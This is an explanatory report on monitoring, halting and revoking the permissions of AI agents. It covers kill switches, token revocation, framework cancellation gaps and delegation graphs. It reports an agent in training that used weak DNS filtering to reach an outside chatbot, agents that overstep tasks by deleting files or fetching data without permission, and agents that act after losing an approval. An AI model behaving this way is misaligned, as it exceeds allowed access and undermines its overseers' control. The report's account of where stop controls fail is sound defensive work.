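Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of an agent on 40 simulated tasks and kept 72 for testing. The monitor detected 94.7 percent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of the safe runs. A second language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6 percent and wrongly flagged 38.2 percent. Lowering the monitor's threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. The best range in the tests was around 0.4 to 0.5. The sample is small. The 11.8 percent represents four of 34 safe runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 27 percent.

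The results may also depend more on the type of task than on anything the agent did. Every research and communication run ended in a violation, as did 80 percent of data-handling runs, compared with 3 or 4 percent of the rest. Across all 357 runs, simply flagging every task of those two types before it began would have caught 97 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 12 percent of safe runs, about the same as the monitor. The monitor does have the advantage of also indicating when to intervene. Another problem is that the violation labels are based on which tools an agent used and not on what it wrote, so an agent that carefully removed private details before sending an email could still count as a violator.

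False alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in the tests, where more than half the runs went wrong. Suppose one in 100 of the purchasing agent's invoices goes wrong and the monitor performs as well as it did in the tests. Out of 1,000 invoices, it would catch nine or ten bad ones and raise about 117 false alarms. Only 7.5 percent of its alarms would be genuine.

With p = 0.075, the decision rule favours removing payment permission. But at 36 invoices an hour, the monitor would raise between four and five alarms an hour, and a four-hour restriction after each would leave the agent without payment permission almost all the time. A narrower response makes more sense, such as holding the suspicious invoice for a clerk, who could easily check five an hour. Several alarms about the same supplier, or one about a payment to a new account, would justify a stronger response.

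Automatic responses are necessary here even though the alarms are unreliable. A warning of three or four steps may amount to less than a minute, which is too little time for the employee on call to respond.

### Redirecting the agent instead of stopping it

Check Point, a security company, argues that most misbehaving agents need steering more than stopping. According to ETN, a Finnish technology publication, the company distinguishes agents that an attacker has hijacked from agents that go too far in pursuing their own task. It wants hijacked agents stopped immediately and automatically, because people cannot react as fast as machines. It considers the second kind much more common. These agents meet an obstacle and then use a tool they shouldn't, delete files or fetch data without permission.

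Check Point proposes comparing each action an over-eager agent plans with the original task. Its system allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones, and tries to offer the agent a safe alternative to any action it blocks. If the purchasing agent failed to match an invoice and then tried to change the supplier's account number itself, the system would block the change and suggest sending the invoice to a clerk. The change must stay blocked even if the agent ignores the suggestion.

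In the company's 2026 experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no security controls. In the decision rule, that would mean a high c and a very low k, which would make redirection hard to beat. However, ETN gives no rates and says the results came from a research environment, not from tests of a commercial product. Check Point also sells security software and benefits if customers see stopping an agent as a last resort. An independent team would need to repeat the experiments before a company relied on redirection to protect a payment account.

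### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

Microsoft is selling a way to connect triggers with graded interventions. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Microsoft vice-president Abdo (2026) announced the company's plans on 19 October, including new features for containing risky agents and continuously adapting protection. According to *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026), these features include dynamic permissions, which give an agent access for a particular task and tighten it as the agent's risk score rises.

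ITWeb reports that an agent under this scheme starts with no authority and does not inherit the permissions of the employee responsible for it. It receives only the permissions its approved task requires, for a limited time, and a verified person must approve actions with a higher impact. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) explains that if the risk rises while the agent is working, the company can stop it from changing data but still let it read. The scheme therefore combines three of the nine interventions: human approval, read-only access and the removal of particular permissions.

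Dynamic Permissions had reached preview, a trial stage before general release, by 17 November. *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) lists controls on agents' access, a catalogue to configure, detections and rules for separation of duties. Separation of duties is an accounting principle under which nobody may hold two powers that together make fraud easy. Such a rule could prevent the purchasing agent from both changing a supplier's account number and paying that supplier.

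The purchasing company might use the preview to restrict the agent's access to the mailbox and supplier records, if both rely on Entra to check who is signing in. The bank probably has its own system, so the company would still need an arrangement with the bank. The company would also want to know how often the risk score is wrong, because automatically restricting access on every false alarm could disrupt purchasing as much as an overcautious employee who can shut the agent down.

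### One switch or several

Some engineers prefer a single control that stops everything, and they have good reasons. A single control is fast, and TechTarget says a kill switch should take effect in fractions of a second because a malfunctioning agent can do great damage in a few seconds. It also spares employees from comparing nine options and estimating a probability under pressure. It has fewer parts that can fail, too. Nine interventions across a mailbox, a bank and a database make 27 combinations to build and test, and the company may discover during an emergency that one of them stopped working months ago.

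The main reply is that people hesitate to use a control that stops everything. On the illustrative figures, they are often right to hesitate. Suspending the agent costs more than doing nothing when the probability of misbehaviour is below 3 percent. If suspension is the only option, an employee who puts the probability at 2 percent should therefore leave the agent running, with an expected loss of $8,000. Removing its payment permission would halve that loss. Real employees probably wait until the probability is much higher than 3 percent, since they will have to answer for a false alarm and may get little thanks for a correct one. Check Point adds that users start looking for ways around security controls that interrupt work too readily.

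People also hesitate to stop a system for reasons other than fear of disruption. Perez describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Stopping an escalator disrupts very little, so fear of disruption can hardly explain why nobody pressed the button. Perhaps they didn't notice it or thought pressing it was someone else's job. A company could have the same problem if it gives its staff gentler controls but never says who may use them.

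Speed matters most when the evidence is strong. If the agent is certainly misbehaving, each minute of discussion costs about $1,700, and suspension is the right choice anyway. If the probability is 6 percent, the expected harm falls to about $100 a minute, and the company could discuss the case for an hour before losing what it would save by removing permissions instead of suspending the agent. A single switch is therefore best for obvious emergencies, but doubtful cases are likely to be more common, and graded controls are best for those.

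For the purchasing company, three settings would probably be enough: no payments, read-only and everything off. The finance clerk who spots a strange invoice could block payments without much deliberation. Anyone who saw clear signs of an intruder, or couldn't decide which setting to use, would turn everything off. The company should test all three while the agent is in the middle of a task, as NHI Mgmt Group recommends, and measure whether access narrows. TechTarget adds that if the agent program loses contact with the software that controls it, the program should switch to a blocked or limited mode until the connection returns.

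## Revoking an agent's permissions

Setting the purchasing agent to "no payments" has no effect until the bank starts refusing its payments. Information about the change must reach the bank, and also the mail service and the supplier database if the company wants to revoke the agent's access to those. Until then, these services will keep accepting credentials that nobody should be using.

### From the order to the refusal

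A revocation takes five steps:

1. List every credential the agent holds.
2. Block new ones.
3. Invalidate the existing ones.
4. Tell every enforcement point.
5. Confirm that each service refuses them.

Most of the credentials on the list come from the company's map of the agent's connections, including the one that the agent passed to the document checker. Copies are harder to find because programs sometimes write tokens into their logs, and developers paste keys into configuration files and forget about them.

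Administrators have to block new credentials before invalidating old ones, because developers usually write agent programs to request a new token as soon as a service rejects the current one. If an administrator invalidates the old ones first, the agent may replace its payment token within a second.

Administrators can easily skip confirming that a revocation worked, but their screen may show a token as revoked while the bank still accepts it. They can check by sending the bank a harmless request with the old token. The request must be one the token used to allow, because the bank would refuse any other even if the token still worked.

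The company also has to decide how much to revoke. AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a private group's draft that is not an adopted standard, lists four options. The company can revoke the agent's identity, which stops everything the agent does, or revoke one capability, such as payment, and leave the others in place. It can also end a single session or withdraw the permissions the agent has delegated.

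### What a revoked token leaves behind

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on somebody's account without knowing the password. An authorization server issues tokens to the program. With each request, the program sends an access token, which usually lasts minutes or hours. A refresh token can last for months, and the program uses it only to get new access tokens.

If the company lets the agent's 60-minute access token expire without revoking the refresh token, the agent program will use the refresh token to get another hour's access. Revoking only the refresh token may leave the current access token working for the rest of its hour.

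RFC 7009, the 2013 standard for cancelling OAuth tokens, lets a program send a token to the authorization server, which invalidates it. The standard requires servers to do this for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. The procedure suits a user logging out better than an emergency, because the request must include the token and come from the program that received it, which here is the program the company no longer trusts. An administrator would normally use the authorization server's own controls instead. The server also reports success when it doesn't recognize a token, so a success message doesn't prove that anything has changed.

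How soon a revoked token stops working at the bank depends on how the bank checks tokens. Some access tokens are signed statements that the holder may, for example, submit payments until one o'clock. The bank can verify the signature quickly, without contacting the authorization server, but it will then accept a revoked token until one o'clock. With token introspection, the bank asks the server whether the token is still active. If it asks before every payment, a revocation takes effect at the next one. Services often store the answer to save time, however, and a revoked token then keeps working until the stored answer expires.

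Short-lived tokens make it less important to notify connected services when revoking an agent's permissions. If the agent's payment token lasts five minutes and the authorization server stops renewing it, the agent loses access within five minutes even if no one notifies the bank.

A company's identity system can also notify other services when, for example, it ends a session or changes a credential, using standard messages defined by the OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). The services must be set up beforehand to receive these messages, and each controls its own response. AEGIS recommends sending such notices to every enforcement point, because points that only check for updates at intervals can have outdated information.

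A gateway can refuse requests without any change to the tokens. If all the agent's traffic passes through the gateway, the administrator can block payments there, and the next payment request will fail. But a thief with a copy of the token could send requests directly to the bank, unless the bank accepts the token only from the gateway.

| Mechanism | What it stops | What it can leave valid |
|---|---|---|
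| Revoking the refresh token | New access tokens obtained with it | Access tokens the agent already has |
| Revoking the access token | That token, at services that check with the issuer | The refresh token, and the same token at services that check only its signature |
| Introspection | Revoked tokens, at the next check | Tokens covered by a stored answer |
| Short-lived tokens | Each token, when it expires | The current token until then |
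| CAEP messages | Access at services that receive the message and act on it | Access everywhere else |
| Gateway check | Requests that pass through the gateway | Direct requests with a copied token |

None of these mechanisms recalls a payment the bank has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* adds that a program may have used the token to obtain other credentials, which can remain valid after the token is revoked.

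### Keys and accounts that several programs share

Revoking a credential cuts off every program that uses it, such as the three programs that shared a password for the supplier records. If the purchasing agent and the payroll program used the same key at the bank, revoking it on payday would leave the staff unpaid. The company could give payroll a new key first, but someone would have to do this during the emergency, after checking whether any other program uses the old one.

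An agent's permissions are harder to revoke when it signs in with an employee's account, which a company may allow to avoid setting up new permissions. If a purchasing agent uses a finance clerk's bank login, for example, the bank can't tell the two apart. It can't make the agent read-only without doing the same to the clerk, who may be the person making payments by hand while the agent is off. Changing the clerk's password may not end sessions that are already open. The clerk's account probably also has permissions that the agent never needed for purchasing.

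AEGIS would require a kill switch that can stop one agent, one session, or every agent acting for a particular person. This again depends on separate identities, so that services can tell agents, sessions and people apart. Outside agents can also be hard to stop selectively. If the document checker uses one credential for two customers, revoking it to stop the first customer's jobs also interrupts the second customer's work. Leaving it in place may let the checker finish the first customer's jobs under the second customer's authority.

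### How much gets through

The number of harmful actions depends on how long the agent can continue and how fast it works:

Exposure = (detection + decision + propagation time + remaining token life) × rate of action

Propagation time is how long a revocation takes to reach every enforcement point, so the slowest service determines it. A token's remaining lifetime matters only where a service keeps accepting the token after it is revoked. The two delays can add up. If blocking new tokens takes a minute, the agent may obtain a 60-minute token at the end of that minute and use it for the next hour.

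Suppose the company takes 15 minutes to notice the purchasing agent's bad payments and decide to revoke its permission. At the illustrative rate of 36 payments an hour, the agent makes nine payments in that time, totaling $22,500. The table adds what happens afterwards, ignoring changes to supplier records.

| What delays the refusal | Further payments | Further loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
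| A 60-minute token | Up to 36 | Up to $90,000 | Up to $112,500 |
| A 5-minute token | Up to 3 | Up to $7,500 | Up to $30,000 |
| A 35-second delay | 0.35 on average | $875 on average | $23,375 on average |

The token figures apply when the agent obtained its token just before the revocation. If the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the average further loss is half as large, or $45,000 for a 60-minute token.

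Detection and decision account for only 20 percent of the worst-case loss with 60-minute tokens, so the company should first shorten its tokens or get the bank to check them. Once the delay is down to 35 seconds, detection and decision account for 96 percent of the loss. Noticing the problem one minute sooner would then save $1,500, while eliminating the 35-second delay would save $875. At that point, the company should spend its money on monitoring and on deciding who may act without asking a manager.

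AEGIS would require every operator to publish its maximum propagation time, which could not exceed 60 seconds for kill switches. At the purchasing agent's rate, a 60-second delay costs $1,500. The draft isn't quite consistent, because it also forbids any use of a revoked credential for an action that is still incomplete when the revocation happens. An operator that takes 60 seconds to propagate a revocation can't guarantee that.

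The sum also assumes a steady rate. AEGIS warns that an agent that knows its permissions are about to be revoked might rush through its most damaging actions first. A thief with the payment token wouldn't need to read invoices, so they could perhaps submit hundreds of payments in 35 seconds. The company should therefore ask the bank to limit the number and value of payments, since a limit in the agent program would not apply to the thief.

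### Okta's manual switch

Okta sells software that companies use to check who is signing in, including AI agents. An undated Okta support page describes the company's kill switch for agents as a manual procedure. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too.

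If an administrator at the purchasing company needs ten minutes to find and disable all three, the agent makes six more payments in that time, worth $15,000. If the administrator forgets the existing tokens and the bank doesn't check for revocation, the agent can make up to 36 more after that, worth $90,000. The name "kill switch" makes this mistake more likely, because an administrator who has just used one may reasonably believe the agent has stopped.

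Disabling an authorization server may also affect other programs, because every agent that gets its tokens from that server loses the ability to renew them. To stop agents one at a time, a company would presumably have to give each its own server, or skip the third step and find out beforehand what the first two achieve.

Policy violations and strange behaviour do not trigger the procedure automatically. Okta tells customers who need a near-immediate response to set up monitoring alerts and write instructions for staff to follow. It plans to offer automatic triggers but had not released any when it wrote the page. Until it does, how quickly an agent loses its permissions depends on how soon someone reads the alert.

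### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a faster system, Control Room, on 9 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can track every research job that uses its models and cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how this works. A job, such as a training experiment, gets an ID from Control Room when it starts and sends the ID with each request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After someone terminates the job, the engine rejects its requests.

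The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching. The engines store recent answers so that they don't have to send a vast number of requests to the central service. An engine can presumably rely on a stored "yes" for some seconds after the job has lost its authorization. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. A purchasing agent that makes 36 payments an hour generates far fewer requests, so its bank could check every payment afresh.

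OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because its research teams write their own job code and change it often. The engines use far fewer software versions, so one check can cover all the jobs, including those with faulty code. The company also searches continuously for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. These searches are necessary because a central check can't refuse requests that don't go through it.

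The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. The research program may also keep running without the model, and might still carry out tool calls it had already received. OpenAI has published no independent test results and no count of false alarms. The system covers OpenAI's own research, not its customers' agents, so the purchasing company couldn't use it.

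An incident at OpenAI in September shows how much the excluded time can matter. An agent in training exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to consult an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitoring model raised the alert within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen. Staff were unsure whether to end the run, and somebody stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. In that time, the purchasing agent would make 90 payments worth $225,000, compared with $875 for a 35-second delay. Control Room accepts stop orders directly from monitoring systems, which could remove most of the wait, although OpenAI's announcement does not explicitly connect the system with this incident.

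### Permissions that end with the task

Much of this work would be unnecessary if agents held fewer permissions when something went wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends permissions that name the resource, the allowed operation, any limit on value, the expiry time, the approval required, and whether the agent may delegate them. The purchasing agent, for example, could be permitted to pay a $2,500 invoice once, to the supplier's existing account, before five o'clock. A thief who copied the credential for this permission could do little beyond making that payment.

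*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that grants permissions to coding agents and withdraws them when they are no longer needed. In one task, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it asks for the second file, Portico checks the request against a written contract for the task and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and the permitted operations. Portico runs the test itself and ignores the agent's claims to have finished. Once the test passes, Portico withdraws the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it.

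The main comparison was between Portico and a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The agents did equally well at their tasks under both systems. Portico refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission after it should have ended, while the other system allowed all ten. In a separate test of outdated permissions to change files, Portico blocked all six forbidden changes and the other system allowed them.

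These results are less impressive than they look, because the other system had no way to refuse. They show that Portico works as designed but not how often an agent would misuse an old permission in ordinary work. A comparison in which Santos-Grueiro kept the same enforcement but let the agents see a wider range of possible actions is more informative about their behaviour. The agents still carried out no forbidden actions, but blocked attempts rose from 67 to 84. Hiding actions an agent can't perform seems to reduce the effort it wastes on them, at least in the four test episodes.

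Somebody also has to write the contracts. If a contract is too narrow, the agent can't finish its work, and if it is too broad, Portico allows actions it should block. Contracts may be easier to write for purchasing than for programming, since an invoice already states the supplier and the amount.

### Checking again when the payment becomes final

Withdrawing a permission before an agent acts may not stop the action if the service has already checked the permission. Santos-Grueiro's test system handled requests one at a time, but a system that handles several at once must check the permission again immediately before the action. Otherwise, the withdrawal affects only new requests. The same gap exists at a bank between accepting a payment and moving the money.

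Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking authority at the commit point, the last moment at which the system can withhold an action's effect. For a payment, that would be the moment the bank moves the money. The bank would need a justification that passes five tests:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it relied on haven't changed.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
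- The payment is exactly the one approved.
- Nobody has cancelled the process that led to it.

A single justification has to pass every test. In logical notation, the rule is ∃J ∀t (there is a justification J that passes each test t), which is stricter than ∀t ∃J (each test has some justification that passes it). The difference could matter to the purchasing company. Suppose a manager approves an invoice, and the supplier's account number then changes. A second manager approves payment to the new account but later withdraws that approval. A careless check would let the payment through because the first approval is still in force and the second matches the current account number, even though neither approval passes both tests.

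Such failures occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories about since-repaired faults in three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did, and in the other five, the approval remained in effect after a change that should have invalidated it.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice on their own that they had lost an approval. Five models did 18 tasks with instructions that stated the authorization rule. When nobody told them about a change, all five usually acted without authorization, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. Timely notices prevented nearly all the unauthorized actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma. Telling an agent about a revocation is therefore worthwhile, but the service still needs to refuse unauthorized requests.

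In another experiment, agents fixed software faults and published the results. Their permission to publish to the live system was revoked, but the software was left unchanged. A service that checked only the software's version accepted all 12 publications by GPT, Fable and Sonnet for which permission had been revoked, while a service that checked authority at the commit point accepted none. In 11 of 12 cases where the agents received no warning, they then published to a separate trial system for which they still had permission. The instructions had named this alternative, so the result doesn't show that agents will generally find an acceptable substitute on their own.

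The bank would have to adopt such a check, because the company can't add one to the bank's computers. If the company keeps the record of approvals, its approval service could issue a short-lived reservation for one exact payment, which the bank would use up as it moved the money. Santos-Grueiro's guarantees hold only if every protected action passes through the check and the policy lists every fact that matters. The check also can't retrieve information that an agent has already disclosed.

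### When the authorization service fails

Extra checks usually add very little delay. Compared with a simpler authorization check, Santos-Grueiro's system added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. That figure excludes the time the simpler check itself takes. A request to another company's server can take much longer, but even a one-second delay would barely slow an agent that pays one invoice every 100 seconds.

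A more serious drawback is that faster revocation makes the agent more dependent on the authorization service. With 60-minute tokens that the bank can verify by itself, the purchasing agent may work through a short failure of the service without anyone noticing. With 5-minute tokens, the agent stops within five minutes of the failure. If the bank checks with the service before each payment, the agent stops at once.

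The bank could instead allow payments whenever it gets no answer. Refusing them costs the company $800 an hour, because it has to pay suppliers by hand. Allowing them has an expected cost of $90,000 an hour multiplied by the probability that the agent is misbehaving. If that probability is one in 1,000, the expected cost is $90 an hour, so allowing payments looks much cheaper.

Refusing payments is the better default, though, because a thief who knows that the bank allows payments during a failure has a reason to cause one. If the agent were under attack during one failure in 50, allowing payments would cost an average of $1,800 an hour, more than twice as much as refusing them. Allowing them would also mean that a revocation might have no effect when the company most needed it.

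OpenAI made the same choice. If Control Room fails, the inference engines refuse all requests until it recovers. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models at the time of the announcement, with the rest to follow within days. Research jobs can usually wait, but for an agent that allocates hospital beds, refusing every request could do more harm than relying on permissions from a few minutes earlier, so the hospital might accept stored answers for a limited time.

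A company can decide separately for each action whether to allow or refuse it when the authorization service fails. For example, a purchasing agent could continue to read invoices and prepare payments while the bank refused to send any. Refusing gives attackers another target, since anyone who can disable the authorization service can stop every agent that depends on it. Clerks who take over the agent's work will need a way to sign in to the bank that doesn't depend on the same service.

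## Stopping sub-agents and work already under way

Suppose the company stops the purchasing agent at noon and gets confirmation that the firm running the document checker has cancelled its task, the agent program has exited, and the authorization server has revoked the payment token. The bank still pays $2,500 to the wrong account five minutes later.

All three confirmations were true. The agent had submitted the payment two minutes before noon, and the bank had checked the token, accepted the instruction and queued it. The bank didn't check the token again before moving the money. The cancelled task belonged to another firm, and ending the agent program made no difference because it had already submitted the payment.

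*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, explains what each kind of confirmation establishes. The table applies their analysis to the purchasing agent.

| Confirmation | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The other side acknowledges a cancellation | It received the request or tried to act on it | Whether the work, and anything the work started, has stopped |
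| The agent program has exited | One program on one server has ended | Queued payments, timers, credentials it passed on |
| The server has revoked a token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Credentials obtained with it, payments already accepted |
| One service reports no pending work | Its own queue was empty when it looked | Messages on their way to it |
| Every program is idle | Nothing is running now | A timer or credential that can start work later |

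### A cancellation is a request

An agent may use MCP (the Model Context Protocol) or A2A (Agent2Agent) to hand a long job to another firm. Under either protocol, a cancellation works only if the other side cooperates. Zhu and Wang examined the July 2026 draft of MCP's extension for long tasks and version 1.0.0 of A2A. Under the MCP draft, cancellation is "eventually consistent", which means a task's recorded status may take time to catch up with the request. A2A specifies only an attempt to cancel.

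The protocol cannot truthfully guarantee that a cancellation will succeed, because the request has to travel to another company's computer, and the work there may become irreversible before the request arrives.

The effect of cancelling a job depends on how far it has progressed. The document checker can discard a job it hasn't accepted. After accepting one, it may have stored the job in a queue that survives a restart. Once the work is running, the checker may have given a credential to its own sub-agent, and near the end the job may finish before the cancellation takes effect.

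After each cancellation, the company should therefore ask the checker's operator whether the task has reached a final state and what else it started. Zhu and Wang would not count an A2A task as stopped unless its operator could list the tasks it had passed on.

### What agent frameworks leave running

Cancellation can also fail inside the company's own agent program. Developers usually build such programs with a framework, a library of ready-made parts that includes controls for cancelling a run, limiting its time and pausing it for approval. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, LangGraph.js (its JavaScript version), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

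For each control, Khan wrote the smallest workflow in which that control could fail. Khan used ordinary functions in place of a language model and log entries in place of real actions, so the log showed exactly when each action happened. Khan decided before each test what would count as a failure.

| Control | Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a tool that runs on a separate thread | The action happens after the program reports the cancellation | All five Python frameworks |
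| Cancelling a tool that Python can interrupt | The same | None of the three Python frameworks tested |
| Cancelling in JavaScript | The same | LangGraph.js |
| Time limit | The action happens after the program reports that time is up | LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft's framework |
| Pause for approval | Another action in the same step happens during the pause | All five frameworks that can ask before acting |
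| Resuming after approval | An earlier action happens twice | LangGraph and LangGraph.js, but not the three others tested |

The first failure matters most when stopping an agent. A thread is a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. If the purchasing agent uses one to send a payment, cancelling the run stops the main program from waiting for an answer, but the thread still submits the payment. The administrator sees "cancelled" whether or not the tool was running in a thread, because the screen doesn't show what kind of tool it was.

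The damage is usually limited to the action in progress, which for the purchasing agent is one payment of $2,500. But if the agent uploaded an hour's payments as a single file, the same failure would let through 36 payments totaling $90,000.

Time limits produced more varied results. OpenAI's framework didn't allow its own time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which at least alerts the developer to the problem. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished, so the limit didn't stop the action and the caller waited past the deadline.

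Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs that engineers often recommend for these problems. It prevented the repeated actions, but a job that sent no regular progress signals still completed its action after a cancellation. When the same job sent these signals, it received the cancellation and took no action. Developers can therefore make a tool easier to cancel by having it send regular signals, but must do this for every tool.

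The approval failure weakens one of the milder interventions available to a company. Suppose the agent requests two actions at once: a payment that needs a clerk's approval and a change to the supplier's account number that doesn't. The framework pauses the payment but may make the change while the clerk is still reviewing the request. Even if the clerk then rejects the payment because the account number looks wrong, the wrong number may already be in the records.

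Khan tested four real models on three tasks likely to provoke this failure. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from 44 percent for GPT-4o to zero for DeepSeek. It happened every time a model requested the actions together. On a separate benchmark of customer-service tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time, and the combination Khan had measured never appeared, although GPT-4o put two consequential changes together in 9 of 52 cases. The failure is therefore probably uncommon in ordinary work, but only because these models usually make changes one at a time. A company that switches models could start seeing it without changing anything else.

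Khan tested the frameworks without a model, so the cancellation results don't depend on one. They show that the failure exists and how it works, but not how often it happens. Khan found 13 public reports of these kinds of failure, two of them about cancellation. In one, part of a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user cancelled it.

Khan proposes SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every action before it happens and refuses those from a cancelled run. In the same 1,200 runs with live models, SoundGate let no action through during the pause. It can't stop actions that don't pass through it, such as those of a tool that a developer forgot to connect.

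### Work that waits for a date or a signal

When a company stops an agent, some of the work the agent has arranged may not have started yet. If the purchasing agent schedules each payment for the invoice's due date, the bank may hold weeks of future instructions that it will carry out without further action from the agent. Suppose the agent works eight hours a day and schedules payments five working days ahead. At the illustrative rate, the bank would hold 1,440 payments worth $3.6 million. If the fault began an hour before the stop, only 36 would be suspect, but the company might have to delay all 1,440 until it knew which ones they were.

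Stopping an agent can start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. If that task is to start a backup, the program might start another copy of the faulty agent.

Lu, a researcher at the Australian science agency CSIRO, proposes a coordinated shutdown for agents under evaluation, which would also suit this case. The company keeps a record of every task the agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the agent can't alter it. When the company orders a stop, a controller uses the record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Before stopping the agent, the controller has to disable anything that reacts to the agent's silence. If some service must continue, a trusted replacement takes over first.

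A separate program then looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Checking whether a scheduled payment still exists is much easier than predicting what an agent will do, so this program can be simple. Lu describes this design but reports no tests of it. If the record is incomplete, the company may have to stop unrelated tasks because it can't tell which ones belong to the faulty agent.

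### A sub-agent that serves two departments

Even with a complete record, the company may not know which jobs to stop. Suppose its audit department also uses the document checker and has given it separate permission to read invoices. When the company stops the purchasing agent, the checker has 12 jobs (again, invented figures). Seven are for purchasing alone and four are for audit. Purchasing started the twelfth, but audit has independently authorized the same check.

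If the company shuts down the checker, all 12 jobs end, including five that audit is entitled to have finished. If it leaves the checker running, the seven purchasing jobs continue, perhaps under audit's permission. One of them might produce a message that an invoice is genuine, and another program might pay the invoice because of it.

A common recommendation is to revoke permissions all the way down the chain of delegation. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that this is necessary when later agents inherit their rights from earlier ones. It works if the checker's only permission came from the purchasing agent, but goes wrong if the checker also has authority from another source.

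Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule. They draw each delegation as an arrow from one agent to another, starting from a trusted source such as a department. An agent has authority as long as it can be reached from some source by following arrows. Withdrawing an arrow e from the graph G should then remove authority from exactly these agents:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

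The formula for T starts with the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and subtracts those that still have it afterwards. If purchasing withdraws its delegation to the checker, the checker still has authority through audit, so it isn't in T. If purchasing had also delegated to a translation agent at a third firm, and nobody else had, withdrawing that delegation would put the translation agent in T.

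A company could make the opposite mistake with the translation agent. Its revocation system may detect only agents inside the company, so it could remove the purchasing agent's authority and miss an agent elsewhere that depended on it.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each, and replayed the runs to see what would happen if particular delegations were withdrawn. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had another source of authority. VERA left the agent running in all 320 cases, while a full cascade stopped it every time. Over a wider set of 1,960 withdrawals, a cascade confined to one organization stopped exactly the right agents only 49 percent of the time. It missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed an organizational boundary.

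VERA's perfect score follows from its definition of the right answer, so it mainly shows that the software works as intended. How often agents share sub-agents in practice matters more to a company. Liu and colleagues examined 28 public LangGraph applications and found at least one agent with several parents in 8 of the 18 workflow graphs they could replay. Sharing is common enough to plan for, though these graphs came from program code, not from records of work in companies.

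A system can also miss agents when several withdrawals happen at once. Suppose purchasing and audit both end their arrangements with the checker on the same day. If the system processes each withdrawal separately, it revokes nothing, because each time the checker still has the other source. The system has to remove both arrows before working out which agents are still reachable. In tests on random graphs, combining the results for separate withdrawals missed at least one agent about 21 percent of the time.

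VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If the checker needed permission from both departments, losing either should stop it, which would require a different formula. Liu and colleagues also do not specify how the revocation reaches other firms or how quickly.

Zhu and Wang trace these questions partly to a 2001 classification by Åsa Hagström and colleagues, which sorts revocations by how far they spread, whether they override permissions from other people, and whether they still hold after a later grant. VERA spreads a revocation to every agent that depends on the withdrawn permission, but it doesn't override permissions from others. The company would also want its revocation to hold after new grants, since otherwise a faulty purchasing agent could delegate to the checker again a minute later.

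The company may not want to revoke anything while it is still investigating. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes that if a sub-agent's own credential is valid but its parent is under suspicion, the sub-agent's affected operations should be restricted on that branch of work only. For example, the checker could keep reading purchasing's invoices but withhold its approvals, while audit's jobs continued as before.

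### Establishing that the old authority has ended

VERA determines which agents keep their authority. It doesn't deal with a payment instruction that an agent sent before it lost its authority. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for that problem, with the aim of showing that one source of authority, here purchasing's, can't cause any further actions. Its main steps are as follows:

1. Record the moment the authority ends. One indivisible entry in a ledger retires purchasing's authority and fixes the list of services it could reach and messages already sent under it.
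2. Forbid new grants. From that entry on, nobody can issue, extend or delegate a permission that depends on the old authority.
3. Place a barrier at every service that can accept an action. After its barrier is up, the service refuses anything that relies on the old authority.
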